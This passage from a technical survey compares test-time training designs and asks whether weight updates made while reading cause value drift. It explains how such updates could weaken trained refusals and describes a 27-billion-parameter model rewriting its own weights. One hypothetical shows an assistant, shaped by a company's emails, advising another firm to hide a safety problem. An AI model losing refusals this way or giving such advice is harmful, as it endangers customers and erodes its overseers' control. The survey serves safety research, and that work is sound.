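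|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | (1.5, 0) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.9 | (1.23, −0.36) |

The second write moves M half as far as the first because M already returns half of the target. The third write reduces recall of the first item from 1.5 to 1.23, even though the new item doesn't contradict the old one. This interference happens because the two keys overlap. If the third key had been (0, 1), which doesn't overlap with (1, 0), recall of the first item would have stayed at 1.5.

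In practice, TTT layers compute gradients in batches, because computing each one from the latest weights would force the hardware to process tokens one at a time. Sun and colleagues use batches of 16 tokens. The layer computes all 16 gradients from the weights at the end of the previous batch, then adds them up in order. In the two-number example, if the first two writes fell in the same batch, both would start from a recall of 0, because the second gradient wouldn't reflect the first write. Each would add (1, 0), and M would reach (2, 0) instead of (1.5, 0).

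Batch size strongly affected performance. In a model with 125 million parameters, splitting a single batch of 2,048 tokens into batches of 16 lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 14.05 to 12.35. With one large batch and a linear inner model whose weights start at zero, the layer is mathematically equivalent to linear attention, which makes it harder to say whether its updates count as training.

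The paper tests two inner models, a single matrix (TTT-Linear) and a two-layer network (TTT-MLP), inside language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Both kept getting better at predicting text as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba, a recurrent model with a simpler hidden state, stopped improving after 16,000. These experiments did not measure the models' values.

### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, start from the same key-value loss and add two terms to the update. Their memory module is a small MLP whose weights M follow

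M_t = (1 − α_t)M_{t−1} + S_t,

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t).

The gradient ∇ℓ measures surprise. It is small when the memory already recalls the right value for a token's key and large when the recall is far off, and a larger gradient changes the memory more. Surprise in this sense is only an error in recall, so a false statement can produce as much of it as an important one.

S_t adds momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next. Behrouz and colleagues introduce it because gradients can shrink quickly after a few surprising tokens, and the memory might then miss important information that follows. The factor η_t sets how much past surprise carries over, from near 0, which drops it (for example, when the topic changes), to near 1, which keeps it. The step size θ_t controls how much the current token's surprise contributes.

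The forget gate α_t shrinks the old contents before the new update is added. A value of 0 preserves everything, and a value of 1 clears the memory. All three factors depend on the current token, through functions learned in the outer loop, so the input influences both what the memory stores and how much it erases.

Momentum changes the result of the two-number example. With η and θ both at 0.5 and the gate closed (α = 0), the first write gives (1, 0), as before. The second adds 0.5 from its own gradient and 0.5 from momentum, so M reaches (2, 0) and recall is exact. At the third write, momentum raises recall of the first item by 0.5 and interference lowers it by 0.36, so recall reaches 2.14 and overshoots the target. An item can therefore keep changing the memory after the model has moved on to other text. If α were 0.1, the gate would remove a tenth of the first write, and the second write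 would give (1.9, 0) instead.

Titans also has what the paper calls persistent memory, a set of vectors placed in front of the input that hold general knowledge about the task. The vectors are learned in training and stay fixed at test time, so despite the name, they don't store anything from the user's text.

The paper attaches the changing memory to attention in three ways:

- **Memory as a context.** The model divides the text into segments. Before each segment, it queries the memory and places the retrieved vectors, together with the persistent ones, in front of the segment. Attention then processes all of them, and its output updates the memory.
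- **Memory as a gate.** The memory and a sliding-window attention layer, which sees only recent tokens, process the input side by side. A gate combines their outputs.
- **Memory as a layer.** The memory processes the input first and passes its output to sliding-window attention.

The arrangement matters for drift because it determines what the memory learns from. When the memory serves as a context, its earlier contents help shape the attention output that it stores next, so a distortion from an early segment could affect later writes. In the gated version, the memory in each block learns from the block's input, so this loop doesn't occur within a block, though memories lower in the network can still affect that input. This is an inference from how the components are connected. The paper's experiments cover language modelling, reasoning, retrieval, DNA and time series, but don't test how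 errors build up.

The Titans models in the paper have 170 million to 760 million parameters. The memory starts each sequence in an initial state and changes as the model reads, so each change lasts until the forget gate removes it or the sequence ends, whichever comes first.

### TTT-E2E

TTT layers and Titans give each memory its own small recall problem to solve. TTT-E2E instead trains the fast weights on the task of the whole model, predicting the next token. If p_t is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, the loss is

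ℓ_t(W) = −ln p_t.

The model averages the gradients over a batch of b tokens and takes one step:

W_i = W_{i−1} − η × (1/b) × Σ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1}).

Unexpected text tends to change the weights more. For this loss, the gradient on the score of the correct token has size 1 − p_t, so it is 0.1 for a token predicted with probability 0.9 and 0.9 for a token predicted with probability 0.1. Titans also changes its weights more on unexpected text, but this loss measures the prediction error of the whole model rather than the error of one memory.

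Tandon and colleagues use batches of about 1,000 tokens, because steps based on a single token can easily make the gradients explode. The fast weights contain nothing from a batch until it ends. Sliding-window attention covers the batch's tokens until then, so the window has to be at least as long as the batch, and theirs is eight times as long.

The researchers updated only MLPs because changing the embedding, normalisation and attention layers in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. They chose to update the last quarter of the network's blocks after experiments on a 24-layer model with 760 million parameters. When only the last layer or the last three could change, the model failed to keep up with full attention as the context grew. Updating six layers was enough, and updating 12 worked about as well. The fast weights in that model, which change in every document, amount to 88 million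 parameters, about 12 per cent of the total.

The researchers also converted a design based on TTT layers into their own one step at a time, which shows how much the choice of loss matters. Replacing the key-value loss with next-token prediction lowered the test loss from 2.819 to 2.806. Using fewer, larger MLPs then changed it by only 0.001, which they consider insignificant at that context length.

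Despite its better prediction, TTT-E2E was poor at exact recall. When 3-billion-parameter models had to find a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, the transformer with full attention succeeded 99 per cent of the time and TTT-E2E 6 per cent. TTT-E2E's updates compress the text and lose details that seem irrelevant. They could lose a user's instruction from 100,000 tokens earlier, while the general style of the text since then might survive, though this is again an inference because the test used passkeys, not instructions.

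TTT-E2E already differs from an ordinary transformer before any of its weights change. It predicted text better even within the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights only need to suit the near future, because later updates will handle the rest. Comparing the two models therefore can't by itself show drift researchers what the updates do. They need to compare TTT-E2E with the same model before its updates.

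In one experiment, TTT-E2E trained on its own output. It and a full-attention model, each with 3 billion parameters, received 8,000 tokens from books and wrote 8,000 more, enough to fill about eight batches. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, then scored how predictable the text was. TTT-E2E's text scored better, and about 20 samples that the researchers read looked reasonable. So a few steps of self-training did not make the writing incoherent. The experiment did not measure whether the text's stance or priorities changed, and it used base models, which had not gone through post-training.

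### In-Place TTT

Feng and colleagues adapt existing transformers, whereas the other designs generally require a model trained for the purpose from the start. The fast weight is W_down, the last of the three matrices in an MLP block. The other two matrices are frozen and turn the input into intermediate activations Z, which W_down turns into the block's output.

The model processes text in chunks. It first applies the current W_down to chunk i and then updates it:

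W_{i+1} = W_i + η V_iᵀ Z_i.

The rows of Z_i act as keys and those of V_i as values. A chunk can affect the output of later chunks but not its own. Chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens gave the best results.

The values come from a learned mixture of the embeddings of nearby tokens, including later ones. In the simplest case, each token's value is the embedding of the next token. In the earlier "Port Selwyn" example, the update links the activations for "Port" to the embedding of "Selwyn", which raises the score of "Selwyn" when "Port" appears again in a later chunk. Feng and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the embeddings and activations, this choice of value raises the score of the correct next token and leaves other scores almost unchanged.

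The loss behind this rule is −⟨Wz, v⟩, the negative inner product of the block's output and the target. It keeps falling as the output grows in the target's direction, however large the output already is. In the two-number example, the corresponding update is 0.5 × v × k. Writing the first item three times gives (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), although the target is 2. With the key-value loss, the first weight would have stopped at 2, because the updates shrink as the recall gets closer to the target. Repetition within one long document could therefore strengthen an association well beyond what accurate recall requires.

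The practical reason for accepting this is that the hardware can compute the updates for many chunks at once and then add them up, because no update depends on the fast weights in its own layer. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) drops the correction term during training for the same reason. When the method answers a question, though, it has the full prompt available, so it solves a regression over up to 8,192 prompt tokens and adds only what the matrix doesn't already produce. It then generates the answer and restores the original weights.

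In-Place TTT needs no new layers, but the model needs more training to use the updates well. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion further tokens and gave a version without fast weights the same training. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, the fast weights raised accuracy from 74.3 to 78.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8 to 77.0 per cent at 128,000.

Later comparisons are less favourable to the original In-Place TTT. When Ouyang and colleagues matched the data, computing power and chunk size, it scored no higher than the released models on RULER. Their own version, which takes its targets from the model's next hidden state, raised the scores of all four models they tried by 2.9 to 4.1 points.

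In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness on questions about long chat histories. In-Place TTT raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only from 33.4 to 33.6 per cent. The researchers suspected that the rule was writing every chunk with the same strength, so they varied the strength for different chunks. Strengthening the writes for chunks that contained the answer raised accuracy to 37.8 per cent, while strengthening those for irrelevant chunks eventually lowered it to 29.6 per cent, below that of the model with no updates.

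Their remedy multiplies each update by a factor λ_i, which is larger for chunks that relate to the user's question. This helps with answering questions, but it favors relevant chunks whether or not they are trustworthy. A passage that argues against the user's instructions might be highly relevant to the question and so produce a larger update.

### Writing to a pretrained N-gram table

Some models contain a large table of vectors. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the model adds information from those rows to its activations. In the seven-task experiment described earlier, Wu changed such a table by ordinary gradient descent, which overwrote its original contents.

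Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, keeps the original table T⁰ fixed and stores changes in a separate patch Δ. The model reads T⁰ + Δ. As it processes a block of text, a small network with 4.1 million parameters, called the writer, proposes a target v for each row that the text uses, along with a gate β between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the write. Each row j then follows

Δ_j ← (1 − w_j)Δ_j + A_j,

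where w_j is the average gate for that row in the block and A_j is the average of gate times target. With a gate of 0.5 and a target of 2, an empty entry moves to 1 and then to 1.5, just as in the two-number example. Writing to a different row leaves it at 1.5, so separate rows don't interfere in storage unless the formula gives two sequences the same row.

The writer is trained before deployment. Afterwards, it writes without gradients, and the patch persists from one request to the next. Each user can have a separate patch, and clearing it restores the original model exactly. A later comparison of measured drift is still needed to show how well the table contains the effects of these changes.

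So far, the method stores information reliably only under narrow conditions. After a second round of writing, a 0.6-billion-parameter prototype trained to answer questions still retained all 16 facts it had stored, compared with two to four for gradient updates. But when Wu paraphrased a question, the stored facts gave no benefit. A larger public model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, used with a writer trained on raw text, recalled only about a quarter of the examples it had written.

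### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed update rule. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python session. The researchers blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning and write it in code. They call this self-rewriting.

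In each session, the model could run up to 200 pieces of code and make 20 test requests. It could inspect its activations, change a matrix and compare the original and edited versions on the same problems. One of its tools computes

W − αuuᵀW,

which weakens whatever the matrix W writes in direction u by a fraction α. If W produces the output (3, 4), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, the new output is (1.5, 4).

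The model often failed by repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. In one case it wrote the same sentence 549 times and never answered. Its best edit reduced such failures and raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8 per cent. In these experiments, the researchers' software tested each edit on reserved problems, and the model then chose whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions.

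Smaller models in the same family could not do this. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion-parameter model tried changes that broke it and then withdrew them. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

The 27-billion-parameter model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had replaced eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy on mathematics to zero. The model found the damaged matrix and raised this accuracy to 33 per cent. The repaired copy also reached 83 per cent of the original model's accuracy on six image benchmarks that the model had not used during the repair.

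The copy doing the reasoning stays fixed throughout the session, although the name suggests a model that changes as it thinks. Its edits affect only the test runs until the session ends, when the edited model replaces it. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment did not test what happens when edits build on earlier edits. The tests measured accuracy, so they could have missed an edit that weakened a refusal or changed a priority.

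The model in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) writes its own training examples and instructions for the update. Supervised fine-tuning then applies them, using gradient descent to calculate the weight changes. Because the update is fine-tuning on text the model wrote, the earlier evidence on drift from supervised fine-tuning applies more directly to this design than to the others here.

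### Research models and public use

As of late 2026, TTT layers, Titans, TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT are still research models. Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS* presents Titans as a specific architecture and MIRAS as a theoretical framework that generalises it. Delta N-gram and self-rewriting are research methods applied to public models, which don't update themselves in these ways in normal use.

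A simpler relative is already in public use. DeltaNet stores keys and values in a single matrix S with the update

S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ,

which is the rule in the two-number example, with β as the step size. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay factor similar to the forget gate in Titans. According to Fan and colleagues, the public Qwen3.5 models combine Gated DeltaNet layers with full attention. Tandon and colleagues name Kimi Linear as another large model that uses them, and Wu reports that Qwen3.8 contains layers of this family, whose stored state disappears at the end of each sequence.

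People already use models that learn key-value pairs as they read, although developers usually call the matrix that stores these pairs a state rather than weights. Larger and more flexible fast weights, such as the MLPs in TTT-E2E, are not yet used in deployed models.

### Weight updates or text memory for long-lived agents

People disagree about whether agents that work for months or years will need lasting weight updates. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that they will need them for "open-ended continual learning". Byrnes compares this to how humanity, between 30,000 BC and today, invented new fields and then further fields that built on them, with no outside help.

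Byrnes doubts that language models can learn in this way, and argues that if they can, it will have to be through continual weight updates. Language models struggle with large bodies of interrelated ideas when nothing similar appeared in their training, and an agent that relied on its context window would have to work with entire fields of knowledge that were not stored in its weights.

Byrnes expects that continual updates would need some objective to keep them on course, and that as the updates grew to outweigh the original training, pursuit of that objective would replace the model's good behaviour. One reply is that developers could keep training the model's character alongside its new skills. Another is that a model might interpret new experiences in light of its existing values, which would tend to reinforce them.

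Text memory, in which an agent learns by storing notes, may be enough for the many jobs that don't require inventing a new field. It is also much easier to oversee, because a person can read, correct or delete a note but can't easily find an error in an updated weight matrix. Its main limits are that notes have to fit into the context window when the agent uses them and that some skills are hard to put into words.

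So far, text has worked better than weight updates for remembering particular facts. The passkey test and the questions about chat histories both suggest that current weight updates add little when a model needs an exact detail. The updates seem more useful for adapting to the general character of a text. In a 760-million-parameter model, TTT-E2E improved prediction even when attention already covered the entire context. Tandon and colleagues also cite work on a robot that learned from its video stream, where keeping the updates helped much more than resetting them.

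None of these experiments shows the kind of learning Byrnes describes. The four main designs couldn't provide it in their standard form because they discard their updates after each sequence. They also learn to predict or recall text rather than to achieve an outcome, so Byrnes's worry about a dominant objective applies more naturally to continual reinforcement learning. Present evidence suggests that text memory is enough for agents whose work mostly requires facts, preferences and written procedures. These agents could keep their weights fixed, so the findings about drift within a context would apply to them directly.

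### Comparison of the designs

| Design | What changes | What drives the change | How often | How long it lasts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | A small model inside each layer | Error in recalling a value from its key | In batches of 16 tokens | One sequence | Research, up to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Titans | A memory MLP | Recall error, momentum and a forget gate | Each token, with gradients computed in chunks | One sequence, or until forgotten | Research, up to 760 million parameters |
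| TTT-E2E | MLPs in the last quarter of blocks | Error in predicting the next token | About every 1,000 tokens | One sequence | Research, up to 3 billion parameters |
| In-Place TTT | The output matrix of existing MLPs | Match with a target based on upcoming tokens | Every 512 to 1,024 tokens in the best settings | One document | Research, up to 14 billion parameters |
| Gated DeltaNet | One matrix per memory | Recall error and decay | Each token | One sequence | Public use, including Qwen3.5 |
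| Delta N-gram | A patch on a pretrained table | Targets and gates from a trained writer | Each block of text | Until someone clears the patch | Research |
| Self-rewriting | Matrices that the model selects | The model's own diagnosis and tests | Once per editing session | Until another version replaces it | Research, successful only at 27 billion parameters |

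## Is a test-time update closer to context or to fine-tuning?

If a test-time update works like extra context, the best guide to how a model will drift is the experiments on goal drift and inherited transcripts; if it works like fine-tuning, the research on lost refusals and shifted stances is more useful. *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein et al., 2024) studies models that keep training on the text they read. It argues that this blurs the distinction between context and fine-tuning, because both condition a model on tokens it has already seen. The answer varies between designs, and for the simplest one it can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

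### A memory that starts at zero

Take a memory that consists of one matrix S, which starts at zero. For each token, the layer computes a key k and a value v and adds their outer product vkᵀ, the matrix formed by multiplying every number in v by every number in k:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ.

After t tokens, the matrix is the sum of these products:

S_t = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_t k_tᵀ.

To read the memory, the layer multiplies it by a query q. Each kᵀq is a single number, the dot product k · q, so

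S_t q = (k₁ · q)v₁ + (k₂ · q)v₂ + … + (k_t · q)v_t.

The output is that of linear attention, a sum of the earlier values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Ordinary attention uses the same match scores but first converts them into positive weights that add up to one.

Suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value 2, and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 1. The memory is then (2, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), and the query (1, 0) returns 2.6. A layer that kept a list of keys and values would also return 1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, so nobody could tell from the output whether the layer had changed a weight matrix or kept a list.

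Sun and colleagues prove that a TTT layer is equivalent to linear attention when its inner model is a single matrix W that starts at zero and the layer takes every gradient at that starting point. The recall loss ‖Wk − v‖² has the gradient 2(Wk − v)kᵀ, which equals −2vkᵀ when W is zero. A gradient step of size ½ therefore adds vkᵀ to W, as linear attention does.

In such a layer, the order in which a given set of keys and values arrives makes no difference, and no update affects the next one. The layer's matrix is effectively one gradient step from its starting value no matter how much input it processes, so the curvature effect in the geometric account of lost refusals can't arise within this layer.

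Gated DeltaNet's update rule does not meet the third condition. *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) describes the underlying delta rule as one gradient step on ½‖v − Sk‖² from the latest state, so the result depends on the order of the writes. Suppose an empty memory with a step size of 0.5 stores the value 2 under (1, 0), then the value 0 under (0.6, 0.8). It ends at (0.82, −0.24). In the opposite order it ends at (1, 0), because the empty memory already returns 0 and the first write changes nothing. Plain linear attention gives the same matrix in either order.

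Dropping the conditions can also make the layer much better at prediction. In 125-million-parameter models, Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 15.23 for both linear attention and the TTT layer that meets all three conditions. Normalisation inside the inner model, smaller batches and learned step sizes lowered the TTT layer's perplexity to 11.99. So the exact equivalence holds for a noticeably weaker layer than the one they recommend.

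### Evidence that TTT layers don't simply memorise

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue that the link to linear attention extends to much more complex layers. They dispute the common account in which the inner loop memorises key-value pairs and queries later retrieve them. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) still describes such layers this way.

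The experiments use LaCT, a TTT design that updates a small MLP in large chunks, and ViTTT, a design for images. If the inner loop memorised pairs, fitting them more closely should help. When trained LaCT models were given extra gradient steps at inference, the inner loss fell, but performance got steadily worse in both language modelling and view synthesis (rendering a scene from a new camera position).

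They then trained new models from scratch with the inner loop reversed, using gradient ascent so that each update increased the recall loss. In another test, they read the memory with each token's key instead of its query, which should badly disrupt retrieval. Neither change had much effect.

| Version | Language model perplexity (lower is better) | View synthesis quality, in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification accuracy |
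|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Queries and keys also looked very different when the researchers plotted them for a trained view-synthesis model. The memory was receiving queries unlike the keys it had trained on, which is poorly suited to retrieval. In a related language-modelling experiment, Tandon and colleagues simplified a layer of this kind to output the value it recalled from the key before the update. The loss rose by only 0.001, which they consider insignificant.

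To explain their findings, Liu and colleagues write the inner model as f(x) = Wφ(x), where W is the last layer and φ stands for all the layers before it. A gradient step on key k adds gφ(k)ᵀ to W, where g is the change in output that the loss calls for, scaled by the step size. After t tokens, the response to a query q is

W₀φ′(q) + Σ (φ_i(k_i) · φ′(q)) g_i,

where φ_i is the earlier layers as they stood when token i arrived, and φ′ is those layers now. The sum has the form of linear attention, with φ_i(k_i) as the key, g_i as the value and φ′(q) as the query. Momentum only rescales each g_i.

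On this account, extra steps hurt because they change the attention operation the model trained with. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of every g_i, and the rest of the network learns to compensate. Queries don't have to resemble keys because the two pass through different versions of φ.

The gradient-ascent result is weaker evidence against memorisation than it appears. Both designs use an inner-product loss, −⟨f(k), v⟩, whose gradient is proportional to v. If the network learns to produce −v, reversing the gradient produces exactly the original updates, and the layer could still store and retrieve as before. The experiments didn't include the squared-error loss used in TTT layers and Titans, which doesn't have this symmetry.

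Other work suggests that these layers can learn to retrieve when a task requires it. *GradMem* (2026) tested LaCT and TTT-Linear in small models on looking up values by key. Its own memory method performed about as well as TTT-Linear with one gradient step, and worse than the best LaCT runs on larger sets of key-value pairs. Linear attention can itself look up values by key, so calling a layer linear attention doesn't rule out memory. The experiments are better evidence against using the inner loss to judge what a layer has remembered.

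Liu and colleagues also simplified both designs step by step until only plain linear attention remained. This raised perplexity from 16.43 to 16.80 in a 760-million-parameter language model. An intermediate version that updated only the last layer of the inner MLP had the lowest perplexity, 15.93. The best variant in *Modular TTT* (2026), a separate search through TTT designs, performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet at 410 million and 1.45 billion parameters. The gap was much larger in the 125-million-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, perhaps partly because those models had no attention layers.

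The reduction to linear attention requires a linear last layer with no added constant. Liu and colleagues say Titans meets this condition, but they did not test it. Sun and colleagues normalise the output of their inner models, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover their layers, although the matrix accumulates updates in the same way. The theorem also doesn't cover TTT-E2E, because it trains on next-token prediction. Even where the theorem applies, φ and g can depend on earlier updates, so errors could build up in ways that they can't in plain linear attention.

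### Context as a temporary weight change

The equivalence also works in the other direction. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that context in an ordinary transformer has the same effect as a temporary change to MLP weights. Suppose attention passes the vector a to the MLP without the context and a′ with it, and let W be the MLP's first matrix. In a block without skip connections (paths that carry the input around a layer),

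Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

If a is (1, 0), a′ is (1, 1) and W is the single row (2, 3), the context raises the result from 2 to 5. Changing W to (5, 3) and removing the context also gives 5. The transformer never changes W, and the equivalent change would be different for the next token. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends this equivalence to other token positions and blocks. Its predictions closely matched the behaviour of a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression, but the paper did not test language models.

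Context can be written as a weight update, and a weight update can be written as attention, so the algebra alone can't determine which drift findings apply. The function of the changed weights before the update matters more.

### Updates to pretrained weights

The case for fine-tuning starts with W₀, the matrix before any updates. In a memory that starts at zero, this term disappears. In In-Place TTT, it is the output matrix of a pretrained MLP. For a token with intermediate activations z, the block's output is

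W₀z + η Σ (z_i · z)v_i,

where the sum runs over tokens in earlier chunks. The sum is again linear attention, but the block adds it to the output of a matrix that helps carry the model's trained behaviour. Feng and colleagues chose MLP blocks partly because these already act as a store of general knowledge.

As a simplified example of how this could affect a refusal, suppose W₀z gives refusal a lead of 2 over compliance, and the update from each of 30 earlier tokens adds −0.1 to that lead. The total becomes −1, so the model complies for this document. The refusal is still present in W₀, and subtracting the sum of the updates' contributions would restore it. Nobody has shown that ordinary text produces contributions of this size and direction.

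TTT-E2E is closer still to fine-tuning. It updates all the matrices in the selected MLPs and computes each gradient at the weights produced by the previous batch, so the curvature effect in the geometric account could occur. It takes about 32 steps over 32,000 tokens, while 25 steps of benign fine-tuning were enough to remove most refusals in Qwen2.5-7B. The step counts are only roughly comparable, because TTT-E2E keeps most of its weights frozen and the two procedures use different step sizes.

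The losses that drive these updates have no term for values. TTT-E2E's loss falls when the model gives the text a higher probability, whether the text is a safety manual or an extremist pamphlet. In-Place TTT likewise rewards matching upcoming tokens, whatever their content. Supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to predict text, and it can shift the model's stances when the text has a consistent slant. Neither TTT method's inner loop includes the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour that reduced drift in fine-tuning experiments.

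Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested updates of this kind on released models without outer-loop preparation. Each model took one gradient step on next-token loss after every 128 tokens of a book. Each step changed only the MLP output matrices in the last quarter of the blocks, and attention covered the most recent 2,000 tokens. Prediction loss fell by 5 to 8 per cent in three models with ordinary attention.

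Updating Qwen3-1.7B's weights while keeping the short attention window reduced its average loss on 20 books from 3.093 to 2.922, whereas expanding the window to 32,000 tokens reduced it only to 3.091. Saka explains that attention copies from earlier text, whereas the gradient steps shift all later predictions towards the document's vocabulary and style. The updates did not store details that the models could retrieve. On long-text benchmarks, the updates recovered almost none of the accuracy that the models lost when limited to the last 2,000 tokens.

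In hybrid models, which combine attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, the same updates reduced loss by less than 1 per cent. Saka concludes that the DeltaNet state had already made most of the available adjustment. If so, a gradient step on pretrained weights and a running memory state make some of the same adjustments, which supports the view that a test-time update is closer to context. However, the main comparison is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, which may differ in more than their attention layers.

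Repeated updates did more damage. Saka trained Qwen3-4B on 30 facts one after another, with 20 passes over each. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 86.5 to 48.5 per cent under strict marking, although the updated matrices had changed by only 0.48 per cent. About 24 of the 38 points lost came from answers in the wrong format. General knowledge scores did not fall.

In another experiment, Saka put a rule in Qwen3-8B's prompt, recorded the model's judgments, and trained it to make the same judgments without the rule. This moved the weights further but changed the mathematics score by no more than 1.5 points. Saka concludes that the training objective determines the damage, not the size of the weight change. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it compares 30 writes to one model with a single write to a larger one, using different optimisers. A stronger version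 of the rule training, using LoRA, made the model much worse at following a different rule in its prompt, so behaviour stored in weights can interfere with instructions in the context.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that test-time updates can weaken trained refusals in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### What outer-loop preparation changes

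A model that undergoes ordinary fine-tuning starts from weights that training never prepared for further updates. TTT-E2E's outer loop does prepare them, by minimising the loss after updates. For two batches with losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and a step of size η between them, the loss on the second batch is

ℓ₂(W₀ − η∇ℓ₁) ≈ ℓ₂(W₀) − η(∇ℓ₁ · ∇ℓ₂).

The outer loop can reduce this loss by improving the model's predictions at W₀. It can also make the two gradients point in more similar directions, so that learning from one part of a document helps with the next. For example, if η is 0.1 and ∇ℓ₁ is (1, 0), the step on ℓ₁ reduces ℓ₂ by about 0.05 when ∇ℓ₂ is (0.5, 0.5), but increases ℓ₂ by about 0.05 when ∇ℓ₂ is (−0.5, 0.5).

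Test-time updates have two safeguards that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, which gives some reason to expect less drift. Updates that made the model incoherent would raise the outer loss, so training should select against them. The layers that stay frozen at test time also train together with the updates and can learn to work with the changed weights.

But the outer loop protects only the behaviors that its training data and loss measure. Let r be a loss that is low when the model refuses harmful requests. A step on a document changes r by about −η(∇ℓ₁ · ∇r), and next-token training on general text does little to constrain that product. A developer could add training sequences in which a harmful request and a refusal follow a long, unrelated document, so that updates that weaken the refusal raise the outer loss. This inference is untested for TTT-E2E, since Tandon and colleagues trained only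 on web text and books and did no post-training.

Preparing a model for test-time updates could even increase drift, because the outer loop favours starting weights from which a few steps greatly improve prediction. A model that quickly adopts a document's vocabulary and style might also quickly adopt its attitudes, although no experiment here measured that.

Preparation also seems specific to the update procedure. LaCT's outer loop prepares it for updates, but it performed worse when Liu and colleagues added steps that its training had not included. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) adds a set of anchor weights to LaCT and pulls important fast weights back towards them to prevent drift. This suggests outer-loop preparation may not be enough by itself, though the evidence comes from a spatial vision task.

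The outer loop aligns the gradients only for the kinds of text in the training data, so an update that helps on familiar text might hurt on other text. Unfamiliar text also tends to produce larger gradients, so the weights may change most where that alignment is least reliable.

Rannen-Triki and colleagues note that online updates improve prediction especially when the test data differ from the training data. In-Place TTT also kept a small advantage on texts twice as long as any in its additional training, scoring 43.9 per cent on RULER at 256,000 tokens, compared with 41.7 per cent without fast weights. But greater length is a milder change than unfamiliar norms. Neither Tandon and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested whether reading text with unfamiliar norms changes a model's later answers.

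### Three questions for classifying a design

Whether a test-time update is closer to context or to fine-tuning depends partly on whether the changed weights hold trained behaviour. A memory that starts at zero has nothing to overwrite, although its output can still influence the rest of the network. Updates to a pretrained MLP can weaken or outweigh behaviour that depends on it. TTT layers with learned starting weights fall in between. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, learning those weights slightly worsened perplexity, from 15.23 to 15.27. The weights may therefore hold little that matters, although learning them made training more stable.

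The effect of a test-time update depends on the loss that drives it. Training on a recall loss stores associations from the text, while training on a next-token loss makes similar text more likely. The closest fixed-weight comparison for next-token updates is supervised fine-tuning on the same text.

Whether a test-time update is closer to context or to fine-tuning depends on how long the change lasts. Resetting the weights after each document makes an update as short-lived as context. Without a reset, the model resembles one that a developer fine-tunes on one dataset after another.

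By these criteria, Gated DeltaNet's updates are close to context. In their standard form, In-Place TTT and TTT-E2E resemble a short fine-tuning run, except that the system resets the weights after every document. For those two designs, fine-tuning research is the better guide to what could change while the model reads, and context research is the better guide to how long the change lasts. If an operator removes the reset, fine-tuning research becomes the better guide to both.

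## Would a model drift because it memorises what it reads?

Training on a document can change a model in ways that have little to do with the document's content, as when a few dozen steps on harmless instructions removed most refusals. The model may also store particular content from the document and then reproduce it or generalise from it in later answers. The resulting change in behaviour is memorisation-driven drift.

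An experimenter can help separate the effect of content from the effect of updating by training two copies of a model on texts that match in length and format but differ in content, such as arguments for and against a policy. If the copies change in opposite directions, the content is at least part of the cause. If they change in the same way, the updating process is a more likely explanation.

*Memory Dial* (2026), a paper on controlling memorisation during training, describes memorisation as a spectrum from exact recall to the reuse of statistical patterns. Models recall repeated content more reliably than rare content, and this tendency is stronger in larger models.

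Suppose an assistant trains on a company's emails while reading them, and the company habitually hides faults from customers. If the assistant can later name the faulty product, it has stored a fact. If it starts drafting emails in the same evasive style, it has copied a pattern of behaviour. If it advises a different company to hide a safety problem, in a situation the emails don't cover, the priorities it expresses have shifted. Testing for one of these outcomes provides little evidence about the others.

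### How a stored fact spreads

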